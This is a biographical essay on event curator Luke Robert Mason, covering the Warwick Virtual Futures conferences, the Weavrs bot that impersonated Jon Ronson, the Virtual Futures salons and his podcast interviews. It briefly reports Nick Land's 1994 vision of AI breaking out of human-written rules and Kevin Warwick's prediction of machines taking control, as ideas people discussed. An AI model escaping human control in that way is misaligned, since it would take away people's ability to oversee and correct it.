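# Luke Robert Mason: a professional biography

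## The Warwick conferences and their revival in 2011

Luke Robert Mason is a British event curator. According to his University of Warwick student profile, *Luke Robert Mason*, he is working there on a PhD about public involvement in the debate over legal personhood for robots, hosts the FUTURES Podcast interview programme, and directs Virtual Futures, which puts on public events about technology and culture. Warwick students started Virtual Futures as a conference in 1994, and it ran again in 1995 and 1996. Mason revived it in 2011, when he was a student at Warwick.

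The conferences belonged to cyberculture, the art, theory and ways of life that grew up around computers and the early internet. MacManus's *Cyberculture 1960s-1990s and the Legacy of Alice Mary Hilton* traces the word to 1963, when Hilton, an academic, coined it for a society that had handed its repetitive work to machines. By the mid-1990s, magazines such as Wired were using it for digital culture in general. The words "transhumanism" and "posthumanism" also come up constantly around Mason. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to extend human abilities and lifespan. Posthumanism is a looser family of ideas that question whether "the human" is a fixed category or should be at the centre of thought. The Warwick crowd did not strictly separate the two. Broadhurst Dixon and Cassidy's *Virtual Futures*, the essay collection that followed in 1998, brought together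 writers who saw the posthuman as a threat to human life and others who saw it as the next step in evolution, the merging of people with machines.

### The conferences of 1994 to 1996

Three Warwick students, Eric Cassidy, Otto Imken and Dan O'Hara, ran the first two conferences. Durham (1995) reported in *Cyber seers*, for Times Higher Education, that Cassidy and Imken were working on philosophy doctorates and O'Hara on an MA in English. According to O'Hara's later biography in Virtual Futures' *How Did We Get Here?*, he organised the events as an undergraduate, which may well be true of 1994. The organisers had almost no money. Imken told Durham that registrations brought in 90 per cent of the income and that only book publishers replied when they wrote to about 50 companies. O'Hara recalls on the Virtual Futures site that a techno club night helped fund the 1994 conference and that they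 raised money the same way afterwards.

Warwick's philosophy department is much of the reason this happened there. Durham described a core of classical philosophers, a group influenced by Jacques Derrida that had once passed for the radicals, and a newer tribe he called the cybernetic materialists. Cassidy defined the tribe as "Nick Land, Sadie Plant and 70 per cent of the graduate school". Land was a lecturer who liked to give theatrical, apocalyptic talks. Plant taught cultural studies at Birmingham and was about to move to Warwick. Both drew on the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, whose *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) proposed that the left should push capitalism's liberating tendencies further instead of simply opposing them. Their sequel, *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), warned that too much acceleration could end in fascism and nihilism. Andy Beckett told this history in a Guardian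 article, which afterxnature's *Iain Grant, Ray Brassier, and Robin Mackay reflect on accelerationism* (2017) quotes at length. Plant told Beckett that one motive was to undermine the "cheery utopianism" of the decade.

People at the conferences argued about this, and not all of them were optimistic about technology. *Charles J. Stivale's Synopsis of VF 1994* (Stivale, 1994), written three weeks after the event, describes the discussion that followed Land's closing talk, "Meltdown". Land had pictured history speeding up in ever shorter steps towards planetary collapse, with artificial intelligence breaking out of the rules humans had written for it. The philosopher Manuel DeLanda replied that people who tear down social structures too fast may find them falling back harder than before. The performance artist Stelarc asked whether Land was preaching a kind of fear of technology. Another participant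 asked Land to name one tool that people could use now, and Land fell silent.

The talk has since become a legend, and its details have changed in the retelling. RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) places it at ten in the morning, before an audience exhausted by the previous night's rave, but Stivale's programme lists it at five in the afternoon. The archive listing on the Virtual Futures site dates the paper to 1995. These slips are small, but they are a reason to prefer documents from the time where any exist.

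Stelarc supplied the claim that mattered most to Mason's revival, that the human body is obsolete. He argued that a two-legged body with two eyes and a 1400cc brain cannot cope with the quantity and complexity of the information people have accumulated, or keep up with the speed and precision of their machines, so people should redesign the body instead of treating it as given. Internet and Comms Today's *Virtual Futures '95* (1995) quotes him adding that a body can die if its temperature moves a degree or two from normal, which is an overstatement, since an ordinary fever raises it that much. On stage he showed a mechanical third arm and let a muscle stimulator move his left arm with 50-volt shocks. The demonstration proved that a machine can drive a limb, but not that the limb needs replacing, and too much information is at least as good a reason to improve software as to redesign the body.

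It is also unclear how much of the argument Stelarc made in those words that weekend. Writing on the Virtual Futures site in 2011, Mason placed the 1400cc passage in the Warwick lecture hall in May 1995. But in his blog for the revival, which *Virtual futures and digital natives* (Wood, 2011) quotes at length, he credited the same passage to Stelarc's "early work". The substance agrees with the 1995 press coverage, but the wording may come from something Stelarc had already written.

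Estimates of the 1995 attendance vary widely. Durham gave 540, nearly twice the 1994 number, while Internet and Comms Today put it at "well over 300". The University of Warwick's *Virtual Futures*, the report on the 2011 revival, gives over 800 without citing a source. O'Hara, in a 2007 note on the Virtual Futures site, remembered just short of a thousand people in the main auditorium on the Saturday evening. Durham's figure looks like the best one because he published it within three weeks of the conference, it is precise, and it fits O'Hara's estimate of some 300 for 1994. O'Hara's thousand need not contradict it, because it refers to a single session on a party night, when people without conference tickets may have come in.

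The origin of the label "Glastonbury of cyberculture", a reference to the English music festival, is similarly uncertain. The Virtual Futures site credits it to the Guardian. The revival report applies it to the 1994 conference and O'Hara to the 1995 one, but neither Durham nor Internet and Comms Today used it in 1995. O'Hara thought the event was closer in spirit to the Great Exhibition, the Victorian showcase of industry, because people came for the thrill of new machines.

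O'Hara recalls that by 1996 the original team had left Warwick and the conference continued under Plant. He came back that year as a DJ. Mark Fisher helped to organise the 1996 conference, according to his biography in Virtual Futures' *No Time*. He was a founding member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, which Plant, Land and others had set up at Warwick. After 1996, there was no Virtual Futures conference for fifteen years.

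### The revival of June 2011

Mason first approached the conferences as a topic for research. His first degree was a first-class BA in Theatre, Performance and Cultural Studies at Warwick. In *Virtual Futures returns*, O'Hara (2011) wrote that Mason was doing a research thesis on how the conferences had influenced philosophy, technology and culture, and was tracing connections from them to synthetic biology, living architecture and transhumanism. O'Hara does not name the degree, but it was presumably the BA, because by 2013, when the CTM Festival's biography *Luke Robert Mason* introduced him as director of Virtual Futures, he was taking an MA in Birmingham.

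The call for papers, ISPR's *Call* (2011), went out in March and presented the revival as part of this wider project. It invited proposals by 1 May, seven weeks before the event, on topics including bio-hacking, life extension, digital death and future cities. It also asked anyone with a past connection to the conferences or to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit to write to Mason.

A Student as Producer research grant from the university's Institute for Advanced Teaching and Learning funded the 2011 event, according to the University of Warwick's archived event page, *Virtual Futures 2.0'11*. The report on the event does not state the size of the grant. The partners were the Centre for the History of Medicine, the theatre and cultural policy school, and Humanity+ UK, a transhumanist group.

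No record shows that the founders handed the series over to Mason. In his 2011 post, O'Hara calls Mason the organiser, mentions no transfer of the name or anything else, and seems surprised and flattered to be a topic of research. The public appeal for old participants suggests that Mason was still looking for some of them in March. O'Hara clearly supported the revival. He opened the conference, discussed it with Mason on BBC local radio, and planned a publication with him. According to a later biography, Cybersalon's *Luke Robert Mason*, the two did consultancy together. The 2011 documents mention Cassidy and Imken only in connection with the 1990s. Most likely, Mason restarted a dormant event as a student, with one founder's help, and kept running it. His second Warwick profile, also titled *Luke Robert Mason*, dates his directorship from 2011.

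The theme was "Digital Natives: Fear of the Flesh?", a digital native being someone who has been at home in a connected world from an early age. According to the revival report, Mason reasoned that the 1990s conferences had been about discovering how closely people and machines were bound together, whereas children born in 2011 would take virtual friends and virtual goods for granted, so the issue was now acceptance. He still wanted people to see through the abstraction, and reminded them that surfing the net means hitting keys that send code down wires. The futurist David Wood, who was preparing a proposal to speak, liked "Digital Natives" but had doubts about "Fear of the Flesh?". He wrote that he looked forward to far-reaching improvements of the body, not to leaving it behind. His complaint is fair, because the title equates every wish to alter the body with a fear of it.

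The conference took place on 18 and 19 June. A notice posted by ISPR the following month, also headed *Call* (2011), lists sixteen main speakers, with Stelarc as keynote. Several had been at Warwick in the 1990s, including Stelarc, O'Hara, the novelist Pat Cadigan and the architect Rachel Armstrong. The newcomers included the Warwick sociologist Steve Fuller. O'Hara opened with skeuomorphs, design features that outlive their purpose, such as the animated page-turn in a digital document. He used them to ask whether technology follows its own evolutionary path and human control is partly an illusion. Stelarc described the infections he had suffered while growing an ear on his forearm. Richard Barbrook, a politics lecturer, argued that the history of computing is closely tied to the military and that the public keeps buying the same futures. Baraniuk recalled in *Imaginary Futures* that Barbrook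 ran well over his time and ended with a demand to invent new futures.

Virtual Futures' *What Happened to Our Future?* describes Cadigan's talk, which she structured as a browsing session, jumping between photographs she had taken in London and elsewhere. She discussed the fear of missing out, which she thought social networks had intensified into a neurosis close to paranoia. She then turned to surveillance, saying that people had dreaded ending up in Orwell's *1984* and had ended up with Big Brother as a game show. She was sceptical of forecasting, including by science fiction writers like herself, and pointed out that almost no science fiction novels had included mobile phones. She argued that people go wrong by imagining the future as a straight line.

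Fisher, by then known for his book *Capitalist Realism*, gave the gloomier talk. He said that much of what the 1990s conferences predicted had come true, and yet "everything has changed but nothing's really happened". Email, then broadband, then the iPod had each changed how people received culture but left the culture much as it was. He believed that culture was slowing down as communication got faster, and that the two were connected. He described phones as parasites that offered a low-level pleasure and spoiled other pleasures by constantly distracting people, and said email had abolished working hours. He did not want to go back to forty years in a factory, and ended by saying he hoped for digital technology that would stretch people's sense of time.

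An objection came within weeks. Carrigan (2011), in *Mark Fisher on Communications and Late Capitalism*, recognised the compulsion but disagreed about its cause. He had checked his email obsessively through much of 2010, and the habit faded when his life improved, although the technology had not changed. He argued that devices make this kind of escape easier without creating the need for it. One person's experience is weak evidence, but it does count against the idea that phones alone produce the craving. It does not address Fisher's larger claim about culture, which has a separate problem. Fisher offered a correlation, and he himself mentioned a rival explanation, that people reach for older forms of culture when economic and political certainties collapse. Both possible causes were present in 2011, three years after the financial crisis.

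### How far to trust the record, and what came of the plans

Mason, who organised the revival, also wrote the fullest account of it. This is an unsigned University of Warwick report, but the Virtual Futures site prints a long passage of it under his name. The report's history of the 1990s is not independent either. Its passage on 1995 closely follows O'Hara's 2007 note, though O'Hara wrote that "a large proportion" of the audience doubted that cyberspace was real, and Mason makes this a large majority. Its list of 1990s highlights comes nearly word for word from publicity for the 1996 conference, which the Virtual Futures site preserves.

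Other accounts of the weekend support his. Motherboard's *Stelarc and the Fear of the Flesh* covered Stelarc's talk and listed first-day lectures on text adventure games, pro-anorexia websites and making life from potash and olive oil. Pain Studies Lab's *Virtual Futures 2.0* (2011) confirms a panel on biotechnology, where one of the lab's doctoral students spoke about art and science. Miah, in *Virtual Futures 2.0*, remembered much discussion of biology and digital technology and enjoyed himself very much. He called it a "retro conference" at which the old guard of cyberculture revisited the internet era. The report puts more emphasis on exploring the next fifteen years, but Miah's phrase better suits the talks by Fisher, Barbrook and Cadigan. Nearly all these witnesses were speakers or guests and well disposed to the event, and none of them gives an attendance figure. The report doesn't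 either, which is odd because it gives one for 1995.

The recordings are the clearest success. Summaries, videos and podcasts were online by 6 July, less than three weeks after the event, and Carrigan had already responded to Fisher's talk by then. The report also describes an archive of over 300 web pages of cyberculture papers and abstracts. The site's archive now lists far fewer items. Most are articles that the university's Knowledge Centre first published about the 2011 talks, and a few are pieces from the 1990s. The older pages may survive elsewhere.

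The plans for written work were less successful. Mason and O'Hara were to study the "cyber-" prefix, which by Mason's account only terrorism investigators, information analysts, the military and the porn industry still used. The Virtual Futures page on 2011 still describes this as work in progress. A book updating the 1998 collection was also planned, but neither of Mason's university profiles mentions one. The call for papers mentioned a possible journal issue, but the report on the event does not. The report also described plans for seminars in 2012/13, but Virtual Futures' *Conferences* has no entry after 2011. Mason went on to run the salons, a series of public evening interviews and discussions.

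## Public events, transhumanist circles and media work, 2011 to 2019

### Beyond Human and the "post-user net"

Less than four months after the Warwick revival, Mason spoke at "Beyond Human", a free one-day conference at Birkbeck College in London on 8 October 2011. Humanity+ UK (2011) organised it with support from Virtual Futures, London Futurists and Zero State, a new movement that wanted transhumanists to become activists. These groups overlapped. David Wood, who had disliked the title "Fear of the Flesh?", was meetings secretary of Humanity+ UK and ran London Futurists. In *Anticipating 2040* (2015), a post on his blog dw2, Wood counts 34 meetings of this circle between March 2008 and the end of 2010, about one a month. He publicised them first through a Humanity+ Facebook group and then under the London Futurists name.

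Wood opened the day by arguing that the progress behind smartphones would also make people stronger, cleverer and longer-lived. He also asked whether it was dangerous to create powerful superhumans without first making people kinder and wiser. The morning speakers were Anders Sandberg on boosting the brain, Ayesha Khanna on future cities, the physicist Philip Moriarty on whether factories could ever build things atom by atom, and Kerstin Dautenhahn on robots as companions. Mason's session, on "implications and controversies", also included Steve Fuller, the Italian lawyer Stefano Vaj, and David Pearce, who had co-founded the organisation that became Humanity+ and wanted transhumanists to take animal suffering seriously. The day closed with talks on getting involved by Amon Zero of Zero State, the biotechnologist and artist Brian Degger, Steve Lowe, and Sarah Marr of the SENS Foundation, which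 works on rejuvenation.

Mason's title was "The post-user net: infomorphology and being human". The programme has no abstract for it, so its meaning has to be inferred from the work he was taking up. Soon afterwards he used "infomorph" to mean an online character made out of data. Infomorphology is presumably the study of such characters, and the "post-user net" an internet where software produces much of the activity that used to come from people. According to the programme, Mason was about to join Philter Phactory, a digital agency, as research director, and would help develop its "post-user software", Weavrs. The biography he gave ISEA, an electronic arts symposium, the same year is almost identical.

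Weavrs were automated characters that published on social media. Belam (2011), who heard the agency's founder, David Bausola, present them at that year's FutureEverything festival, described them in *Robots and Weavrs* as bots with personalities but without true AI. A customer entered keywords for a character's traits and interests in a web form. The software connected those keywords and published the results, about 40 blog posts a day according to NEXT Conference's *David Bausola* (2012). Each character also had a notional physical location, which the software used when looking for material. Bausola's commercial starting point was to license the platform to ethnographers, who study how groups of people live. People also used it to make corporate elves, parodies, political figureheads and lures on dating sites, according to NEXT Conference's speaker page, *David Bausola*.

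Bausola's main evidence for a post-human internet was that 51 per cent of internet traffic was non-human. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the figure covers every kind of bot, service and agent, including programs that index web pages, which nobody could meet as characters. Traffic also measures how much data moves, which is a poor guide to who is taking part in a conversation.

### The Jon Ronson account

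The best-documented Weavr is one Mason announced himself. In *So You've Been Publicly Shamed*, the journalist Jon Ronson writes that in early January 2012 he noticed a Twitter account with his name and photograph that professed a passion for strange food. A few weeks earlier, Mason had commented under a video about spambots that Ronson had made for the Guardian's site, "we've built Jon his very own infomorph". Ronson asked him to take the spambot down. Mason replied that they preferred the term infomorph, and that it was not taking Ronson's identity but "repurposing social media data into an infomorphic aesthetic". A month later, the account had about fifty followers and was posting twenty times a day about Ronson's imaginary soirées.

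Mason then agreed to a filmed meeting and brought Bausola and O'Hara. O'Hara, who did most of the talking, argued that many people share a name, that Ronson's online persona was already artificial, and that Ronson was really protecting a brand. The comparison with namesakes fails because a namesake does not use your photograph. Whether a Twitter persona is artificial matters less than O'Hara thought, because even a brand can be misrepresented, and followers who knew Ronson in person were reading the account.

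In a Guardian column, the three men gave a different justification, saying they wanted to expose the algorithms that run Wall Street and manipulate everyone's lives. Brooks (2012) sided with them on this in the New Statesman, complaining that traders were gambling with other people's pensions using models whose parameters they did not know. He thought someone had to keep protesting loudly about it. Ronson never understood how pretending that he ate wasabi dumplings would help, and he had the better argument. The account showed how easily software can attribute invented statements to a real person, but it taught nobody anything about trading. The team could have made the same point with copies of themselves.

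Viewers of the video overwhelmingly sided with Ronson, and some wished the three men a painful death. The team retired the account on 2 April 2012. Ronson was delighted at first, then grew curious about what the crowd had done. His publisher, Pan Macmillan, traces his book on public shaming to this episode on its page *When Jon Ronson met the creators of his Twitter impersonator*.

Ronson was a party to the quarrel and tells it for laughs, but he quotes the tweets and filmed the meeting. He attributes no line to Mason alone. In Philosophy for Life's *Creepy sociology chat-bots*, a blogger who had met Mason at a lecture thought that he looked uncomfortable and doubtful about some of the others' answers, and blamed the two older men. The blogger is unreliable on details, calling all three men sociologists although Mason's degree was in theatre and O'Hara taught literature. But he reports first-hand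 how Mason described the product. Mason said that the software built a profile from data on someone's Wikipedia page, and that you might have a long conversation with it on Twitter without realising.

How long Mason worked for Philter Phactory is unclear. The 2011 biographies announced the job before he started it. Ronson understood that Bausola had built the bot while Mason and O'Hara provided "research and consultancy", which sounds looser than a research directorship. Mason was certainly involved from late 2011 into the spring of 2012, and his 2013 biography for the CTM Festival does not mention the company.

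### From a conference to a series of salons

By then he was taking an MA in Media Arts Philosophy Practice at the Centre for Fine Arts Research in Birmingham, which he later completed. He also belonged to an artist collective called the Institute of Unnecessary Research. An undated biography on the website of Cybersalon, a group that holds public events about technology, says he was a member of the Institute for four years. It also says he and O'Hara advised companies on the wider social effects of their products. Philter Phactory is the only client on record.

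Virtual Futures was nearly dormant from 2012 to 2014. *Salons*, its own event listing, has one event for 2012, on images and the "semi-artificial imagination", and one for 2013, which reunited a panel from the 1995 conference. It has none for 2014, three for 2015, seven for 2016, nineteen for 2017, ten for 2018 (excluding a duplicate) and six for 2019. Although Mason's biographies date his directorship from 2011, most of the regular series took place between 2016 and 2019.

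The format also changed. The 2016 events were mostly about subjects such as virtual reality, brain stimulation and engineered life. By 2019, five of the six were interviews with people who had new books out, including Aaron Bastani on *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* and the psychologist Julia Shaw on evil. Book interviews suit a small organiser because an author with a book to sell has a reason to turn up. The guests in between were a mixed group, and few would have called themselves transhumanists. They included the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, Aubrey de Grey, who believes that the first people to live to 1,000 have already been born, McKenzie Wark, who had last come in 1995, and critics of the technology industry such as Adam Greenfield and James Bridle.

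Mason's fullest biography, on the site of the Institute of Unnecessary Research, lists the British Library, the Science Museum, the Victoria and Albert Museum, IBM Watson and Nesta, an innovation foundation, as partners. Speakers usually write their own biographies, and SXSW, the Texas festival that published one for Mason in 2019, notes that participants generate its descriptions. Virtual Futures lists a 2017 panel on AI and weapons at the Science Museum's late openings, and Mason has described interviewing a performer at the Victoria and Albert Museum during the London Design Festival. The biography is the only source for the claims about the British Library and Nesta.

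IBM Watson is the one partner confirmed by an outside source. On 11 August 2015 Virtual Futures held a panel at IBM's New York offices, moderated by the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff. He later released an excerpt on his podcast Team Human, in *EP. 53 IBM Watson "If I Only Had A Brain"* (2017), which credits Virtual Futures as producer and thanks Mason for the audio. The transcript is in Virtual Futures' *Virtually Human* (2015). Rushkoff began by asking IBM's Michael Karasick what the company meant when it claimed that Watson, its question-answering system, "has confidence" in an answer. Karasick explained that Watson combined hundreds of scoring functions, none of them precise, to rank possible answers and estimate how likely each was to be right. Rushkoff wanted IBM to describe it that way because he thought people who hear that a machine has confidence start to imagine a being. Karasick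 said he was not hung up on the word.

O'Hara compared Watson with the wheels of Ramon Llull, a 13th-century mystic who turned discs marked with words such as "wisdom" and "truth" to produce messages. By O'Hara's account, Llull's disciples knew that a single machine did not work but believed that combining many would correct the errors. The comparison is entertaining but unfair. Combining imprecise methods improves the result when their mistakes differ and someone can check the answers, and IBM had quiz questions with known answers to check against, which Llull lacked.

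Martine Rothblatt, the chief executive of a biotechnology company, asked what people would owe to a "mind clone", software that someone takes to be themselves or their mother. Rushkoff objected that such questions distract from the damage algorithms can already do, for example by crashing a stock market. The Weavrs team had tried to make a similar point in 2012 through a fake Jon Ronson, but it came across much better in a discussion.

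### Nigel Ackland's arm

Mason moderated the salon of 31 May 2016, at Lights of Soho in London, which was about "prosthetic envy", where people say they would give up a healthy limb for a bionic one. The panelists were Nigel Ackland and Nicky Ashwell, who both used bebionic hands; James Young, who had helped design his own artificial arm; and Cathrine Disney, who was born without a limb. Ackland had crushed his right forearm in an accident at work and chosen to have it amputated below the elbow. According to Webit's *Nigel Ackland*, he became the first long-term tester of the bebionic V3 five years later.

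Years later, in Hyperscale's *#E58 The Future of Humanity With Luke Robert Mason*, Mason recalled that when Ackland showed his prosthetic arm at Virtual Futures events, people looked at it with awe and asked how to get one. At the bar afterwards, Ackland would tell Mason that being able to spin his wrist all the way round felt like an enhancement, but that most of all he felt different. The arm also hurt where it met his body. A traumatic injury leaves sharp bone under soft skin, and the heavy device hung from his stump by a kind of suction sock that rubbed all day and made him sweat.

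This is Mason's recollection of private conversations, but other accounts support it. Virtual Futures' announcement, *Prosthetic Envy* (2016), already warned about pain, abrasions and breakages. According to an essay on the digitransglasgow site, the panellists quickly insisted that artificial limbs were not as good as natural ones because they chafed, needed charging and broke easily. Ackland had lost his bionic fingers while walking a dog, and Disney chose not to wear a prosthesis.

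Ackland could also be much more positive. In Singularity Weblog's *Nigel Ackland* he said that having the arm was "like being human again" and that psychologically he would not be without it. He could shake hands, hold a phone and wash his other hand. His statements are consistent because the arm was far better for him than a passive prosthesis or no hand, but would have been a painful downgrade for his admirers, who had two healthy arms. It is also doubtful how many of them had prosthetic envy in the strict sense, since asking where to get an arm like that does not mean agreeing to an amputation.

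The performer Viktoria Modesta, who has a prosthetic leg, faced a milder form of the same expectation. Before the interview at the Victoria and Albert Museum, she texted Mason to ask if he would mind her not wearing one of her designer legs. He concluded that audiences wanted a prototype of the future human. Mason has been cautious with his own body. At a biohacking conference in Austin he turned down a microchip implant, partly because everyone had been drinking. He has also avoided genetic tests for fear of the nocebo effect, in which expecting harm makes a person ill. He worried that learning he had a high risk of heart attack would cause enough stress to bring one on.

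### AI risk and fiction, 2017 to 2019

On 5 July 2017 Mason interviewed Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, about the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to improve itself could rapidly surpass people. Tallinn had invested in DeepMind and served as a director. He had also funded research into the dangers of AI and co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. Virtual Futures' *Intelligence Explosion* (2017) lists LIBRARY London as the venue and the accounting firm PwC as a supporter. Time Out's ticket page, *Intelligence Explosion*, shows that the event sold out.

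The same year, Virtual Futures began holding evenings of short stories. The Kurzweil Library's *Near-Future Fictions Vol. 01* (2017) advertised the first, on 27 February, and called for work that offered an alternative to the "evangelisation of technology by the tech-elite". Virtual Futures' *Near-Future Fictions* lists ten more themes by 2019, including infection, reproduction, war and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The New School hosted an edition in New York, and Andrew Wallace wrote three pieces about the series for Vector, the magazine of the British Science Fiction Association. O'Hara, Tom Ward and Stephen Oram, but not Mason, edited an anthology of eighteen stories on subjects including killer voice-controlled speakers and AIs with mental health disorders. Virtual Futures' *Science Meets Science Fiction* describes a project by Oram, Virtual Futures and Christine Aicardi of King's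 College London that used science fiction to get scientists talking with other people.

### Science Nonfiction and No Troublemakers Media

By 2018 Mason was also hosting "Science Nonfiction", a web documentary series from the technology news site Futurism, according to his Advertising Week biography from that year. In the first season he travelled across the United States to meet companies whose products had once existed only in fiction and were starting to appear in homes, cars and workplaces. His 2019 SXSW biography repeats the Advertising Week text, so the two count as one source. Both also list contributions to the BBC, the Guardian, the Discovery Channel, VICE Motherboard and Wired, which could mean anything from writing an article to giving a quote. Ronson confirms one such contribution, the Guardian column that Mason wrote with Bausola and O'Hara.

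Mason founded a production company, No Troublemakers Media. According to his Institute of Unnecessary Research biography, it has produced several podcasts and made science content for clients including MIT Technology Review and PBS. No outside credit supports the claim about those two clients. His podcast work is easier to confirm because Rushkoff's programme, Team Human, names him in its credits. *Mark Pesce* lists him as editing and mixing the audio, and *Ep. 129 Clive Thompson* gives him the unexplained title "our virtual futurist".

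## The FUTURES Podcast and its guests

The FUTURES Podcast began as a relaunch of the Virtual Futures Podcast, which Mason had started in August 2017. In Mason's *VF000 Trailer* (2017), he proposed to look at the future through a "techno-philosophical lens". The trailer's music was by 0rphan Drift, an artists' collective from the same 1990s scene as the Warwick conferences. That podcast had seven episodes. The first was with Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, and the last was Mason's *VF007 Trust Shift* (2017), an hour with the writer Rachel Botsman, released on 5 October.

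FUTURES Podcast released a trailer on 5 December 2019 and six episodes on 9 December. All six have the same guests and subjects as the old podcast's first six episodes from 2017, in the same order, and Botsman's episode followed on 17 December. They are almost certainly the old recordings with new introductions. The notes to *VF001 Cyborg Experiments* (2017) and *Cyborg Experiments w/ Prof. Kevin Warwick* (2019) contain the same quotation from Warwick. In the interview, Mason mentions Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink as news of the last couple of months, which fits 2017 much better than 2019. The first guest who had not been on the old podcast was Jeremy Bailenson, whose episode on virtual reality came out on 23 December.

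The latest episode on the *FUTURES Podcast*'s own list is number 86, with the physicist Paul Davies, released on 15 April 2026. Its feed then held 99 items: the 86 numbered episodes, 12 bonus episodes and the trailer. The pace has slowed a lot, from 62 numbered episodes in the first two and a half years to only 24 from July 2022 to April 2026. Mason released nothing between 12 February 2025 and 18 February 2026.

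### Format and premise

Most episodes are a single long interview. Those in Mason's newsletter archive for January to May 2024 last 27 to 97 minutes. He produces and hosts the programme himself, with help from an audio assistant and a transcriber. He has recorded some episodes before a live audience, including one with Pat Cadigan at the Science Museum in October 2022 and a panel on enhancement at Kings Place in London in February 2023. Audience questions can come late in an episode, starting after 71 minutes in *Dawn of the Transhuman Era w/ Prof. Steve Fuller*.

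Many episodes have full transcripts, but their quality varies. The transcript of *Thinking Through the Machine w/ Prof. Steve Fuller* is unedited AI output, and it quotes Mason asking about the revival of "atheism" on Twitter when he plainly meant the aphorism.

On *The Podcast*, the FUTURES Podcast's page about the show, Mason writes that some of his guests' predictions will be preferable and others may seem impossible, but "none of them are inevitable". He now says these words at the start of the show. The Warwick interview opens instead with a call to bury the 20th century and begin work on the 21st. The newer line is more modest, and some guests would disagree with it. Warwick, for example, told Mason flatly that humans will go for the upgrade and that some people will get left behind.

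### From enhancement to AI

Of the first fourteen episodes, up to April 2020, four were about altering the human body or mind and four about virtual reality, digital sex or digital art. Three dealt with electronic waste, labour in the electronics industry, and trust. Only one, with Arthur I. Miller on machine creativity, was mainly about AI.

The 34 episodes since July 2022 have a different balance of subjects. Enhancement was still a regular subject at first. In *Moral Enhancement Technologies w/ James Hughes*, Hughes, a sociologist, wanted people to have enough control over their brains to try out different personalities and keep the ones that suited them. Elise Bohan, a historian of transhumanism, appeared twice, and the bioethicist Sarah Chan discussed editing human genes and making animals cleverer. The last of these episodes came out in July 2023. Only one since then has been mainly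 about improving people's abilities, an interview with Pattie Maes of MIT about wearable devices that support memory and learning.

AI has become a frequent subject. Five of the 34 episodes are mainly about AI or robots, starting in April 2023 with David Gunkel, a media scholar who makes a philosophical case for robot rights. Six more discuss AI in connection with another subject, such as esports or quantum physics. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT five months before Gunkel's episode is the obvious explanation, and Mason's doctoral research on robots would also have drawn him to the subject.

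The political episodes are also more pointed than they used to be. In March and April 2024 alone, FUTURES Podcast featured Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen on the environmental harm of data centres, Joshua Dávila on using blockchain against capitalism, and Jeremy Gilbert, Alex Williams and Alison Winch on the power of Silicon Valley's billionaires. Neurotechnology and space remain minor subjects. Two recent episodes are about devices that read the brain, and one, with Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, is about how hard it would be to live on Mars. Many of the other episodes are about ways of imagining the future, such as science fiction, design and long-term thinking.

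### How Mason questions his guests

Mason mostly encourages his guests to explain their views. He raises the standard objections, often attributing them to critics or the public, but he seldom presses a guest who answers badly.

The Warwick interview is a good example. Warwick had a radio identification chip implanted in his body in 1998 and electrodes implanted in the nerves of his left arm in 2002. He told Mason that while in New York he had used signals from his nervous system to move a robot hand in Reading, and had felt its grip as electrical pulses. His main claim was about AI. In a 1997 book he had imagined intelligent machines in control by 2050, with people surviving at best as pets or in a zoo. He thought the only alternative was to join the machines by putting AI into ourselves.

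Mason asked about the public's visceral dislike of implants, about losing one's sense of self, and about whether governments would forbid such changes. These were good questions, but Mason did not challenge Warwick's weak answers. When Mason raised the fear that technology is a means of control, Warwick attacked people who deny that intelligent machines are dangerous, then imagined how people with implants would look down on the "silly noises" of ordinary speech. Mason moved on to nation-states and never asked why an AI that is dangerous outside the body would be safe inside it, as Warwick's argument requires. Mason also said that some European organisations were telling their employees to get chipped, and took this as a sign that the technology had become socially acceptable, but an implant that people need to get into the office is poor evidence of acceptance.

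He did better with Max More and Natasha Vita-More, two founders of modern transhumanism, whom he interviewed at Futurism's offices in New York. More was then running Alcor, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them. Vita-More designed "Primo Posthuman", a concept for a replacement body, in 1996. They discussed morphological freedom, the right to modify yourself however you choose, in FUTURES Podcast's *History of Transhumanism w/ Max More & Natasha Vita-More* (February 2020).

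More sees this as a right to be left alone, so a government could not make everyone take an upgrade because cleverer citizens would pay more tax. He also does not want people to have a right to receive treatments, since the state would then start deciding which ones they could have. He accepts some limits. He would probably not allow a change to the brain that made people feel better the more danger they were in and sent them on killing rampages. He found it tricky that some blind parents might want to make a child blind.

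Mason's best question was whether morphological freedom has to be about enhancement. He gave the example of Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist who hears colours through an antenna and sees this as a different sense, not an upgrade. Mason had used the same example with Warwick, who insisted that Harbisson now had an ability beyond what humans have. More was readier than Warwick to concede the point. He said that morphological freedom covers any change, including a change of gender, and that he had stressed augmentation because nobody else did.

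Mason then suggested that if everyone upgraded themselves in the same way, a single infection might wipe them all out. More pointed out that Mason had just been worrying about the opposite, people becoming too different, and said that you can never get everybody to do the same thing. He expected some people to refuse all enhancement and perhaps live in their own communities, like the Amish. This answer doesn't fit well with both guests' argument that enhancement would not stay with the rich. They cited the phone, which started with a few wealthy buyers and spread to nearly everyone. Mason did not point out that if enhancements spread like that, most people could easily end up with the same few.

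He also asked whether transhumanism is too self-centred, all "me, me, me". Vita-More replied that airlines tell passengers to put on their own oxygen mask before helping others. But every seat has a mask that takes seconds to put on, whereas treatments for ageing might stay scarce and expensive for decades. When Mason raised the criticism that transhumanism is mostly white men discussing what women might do with themselves, Vita-More largely agreed. She said that women had not been at the early meetings and that almost everyone there had ignored her. Then she blamed herself for having studied painting, which she compared to taking a philosophy degree today. Mason joined in the joke, and More changed the subject.

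Mason rarely corrects facts either. When Vita-More said that humans had not evolved for 200,000 years, More, not Mason, objected. In the Fuller episode, recorded at Warwick in November 2025, Fuller said that Twitter had cut its limit from 280 characters to 140. Twitter had actually raised it from 140 to 280, but Mason did not correct him. Mason had reason to be polite, because Fuller is his PhD supervisor, as he told the audience at the start. Most of his questions invited Fuller to expand on passages from Fuller's new book.

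This approach lets guests explain their ideas at length and in their own terms, including the less attractive parts. A more combative interviewer might not have got Warwick to be so frank about how he would regard ordinary people. But listeners have to think of many of the objections themselves.

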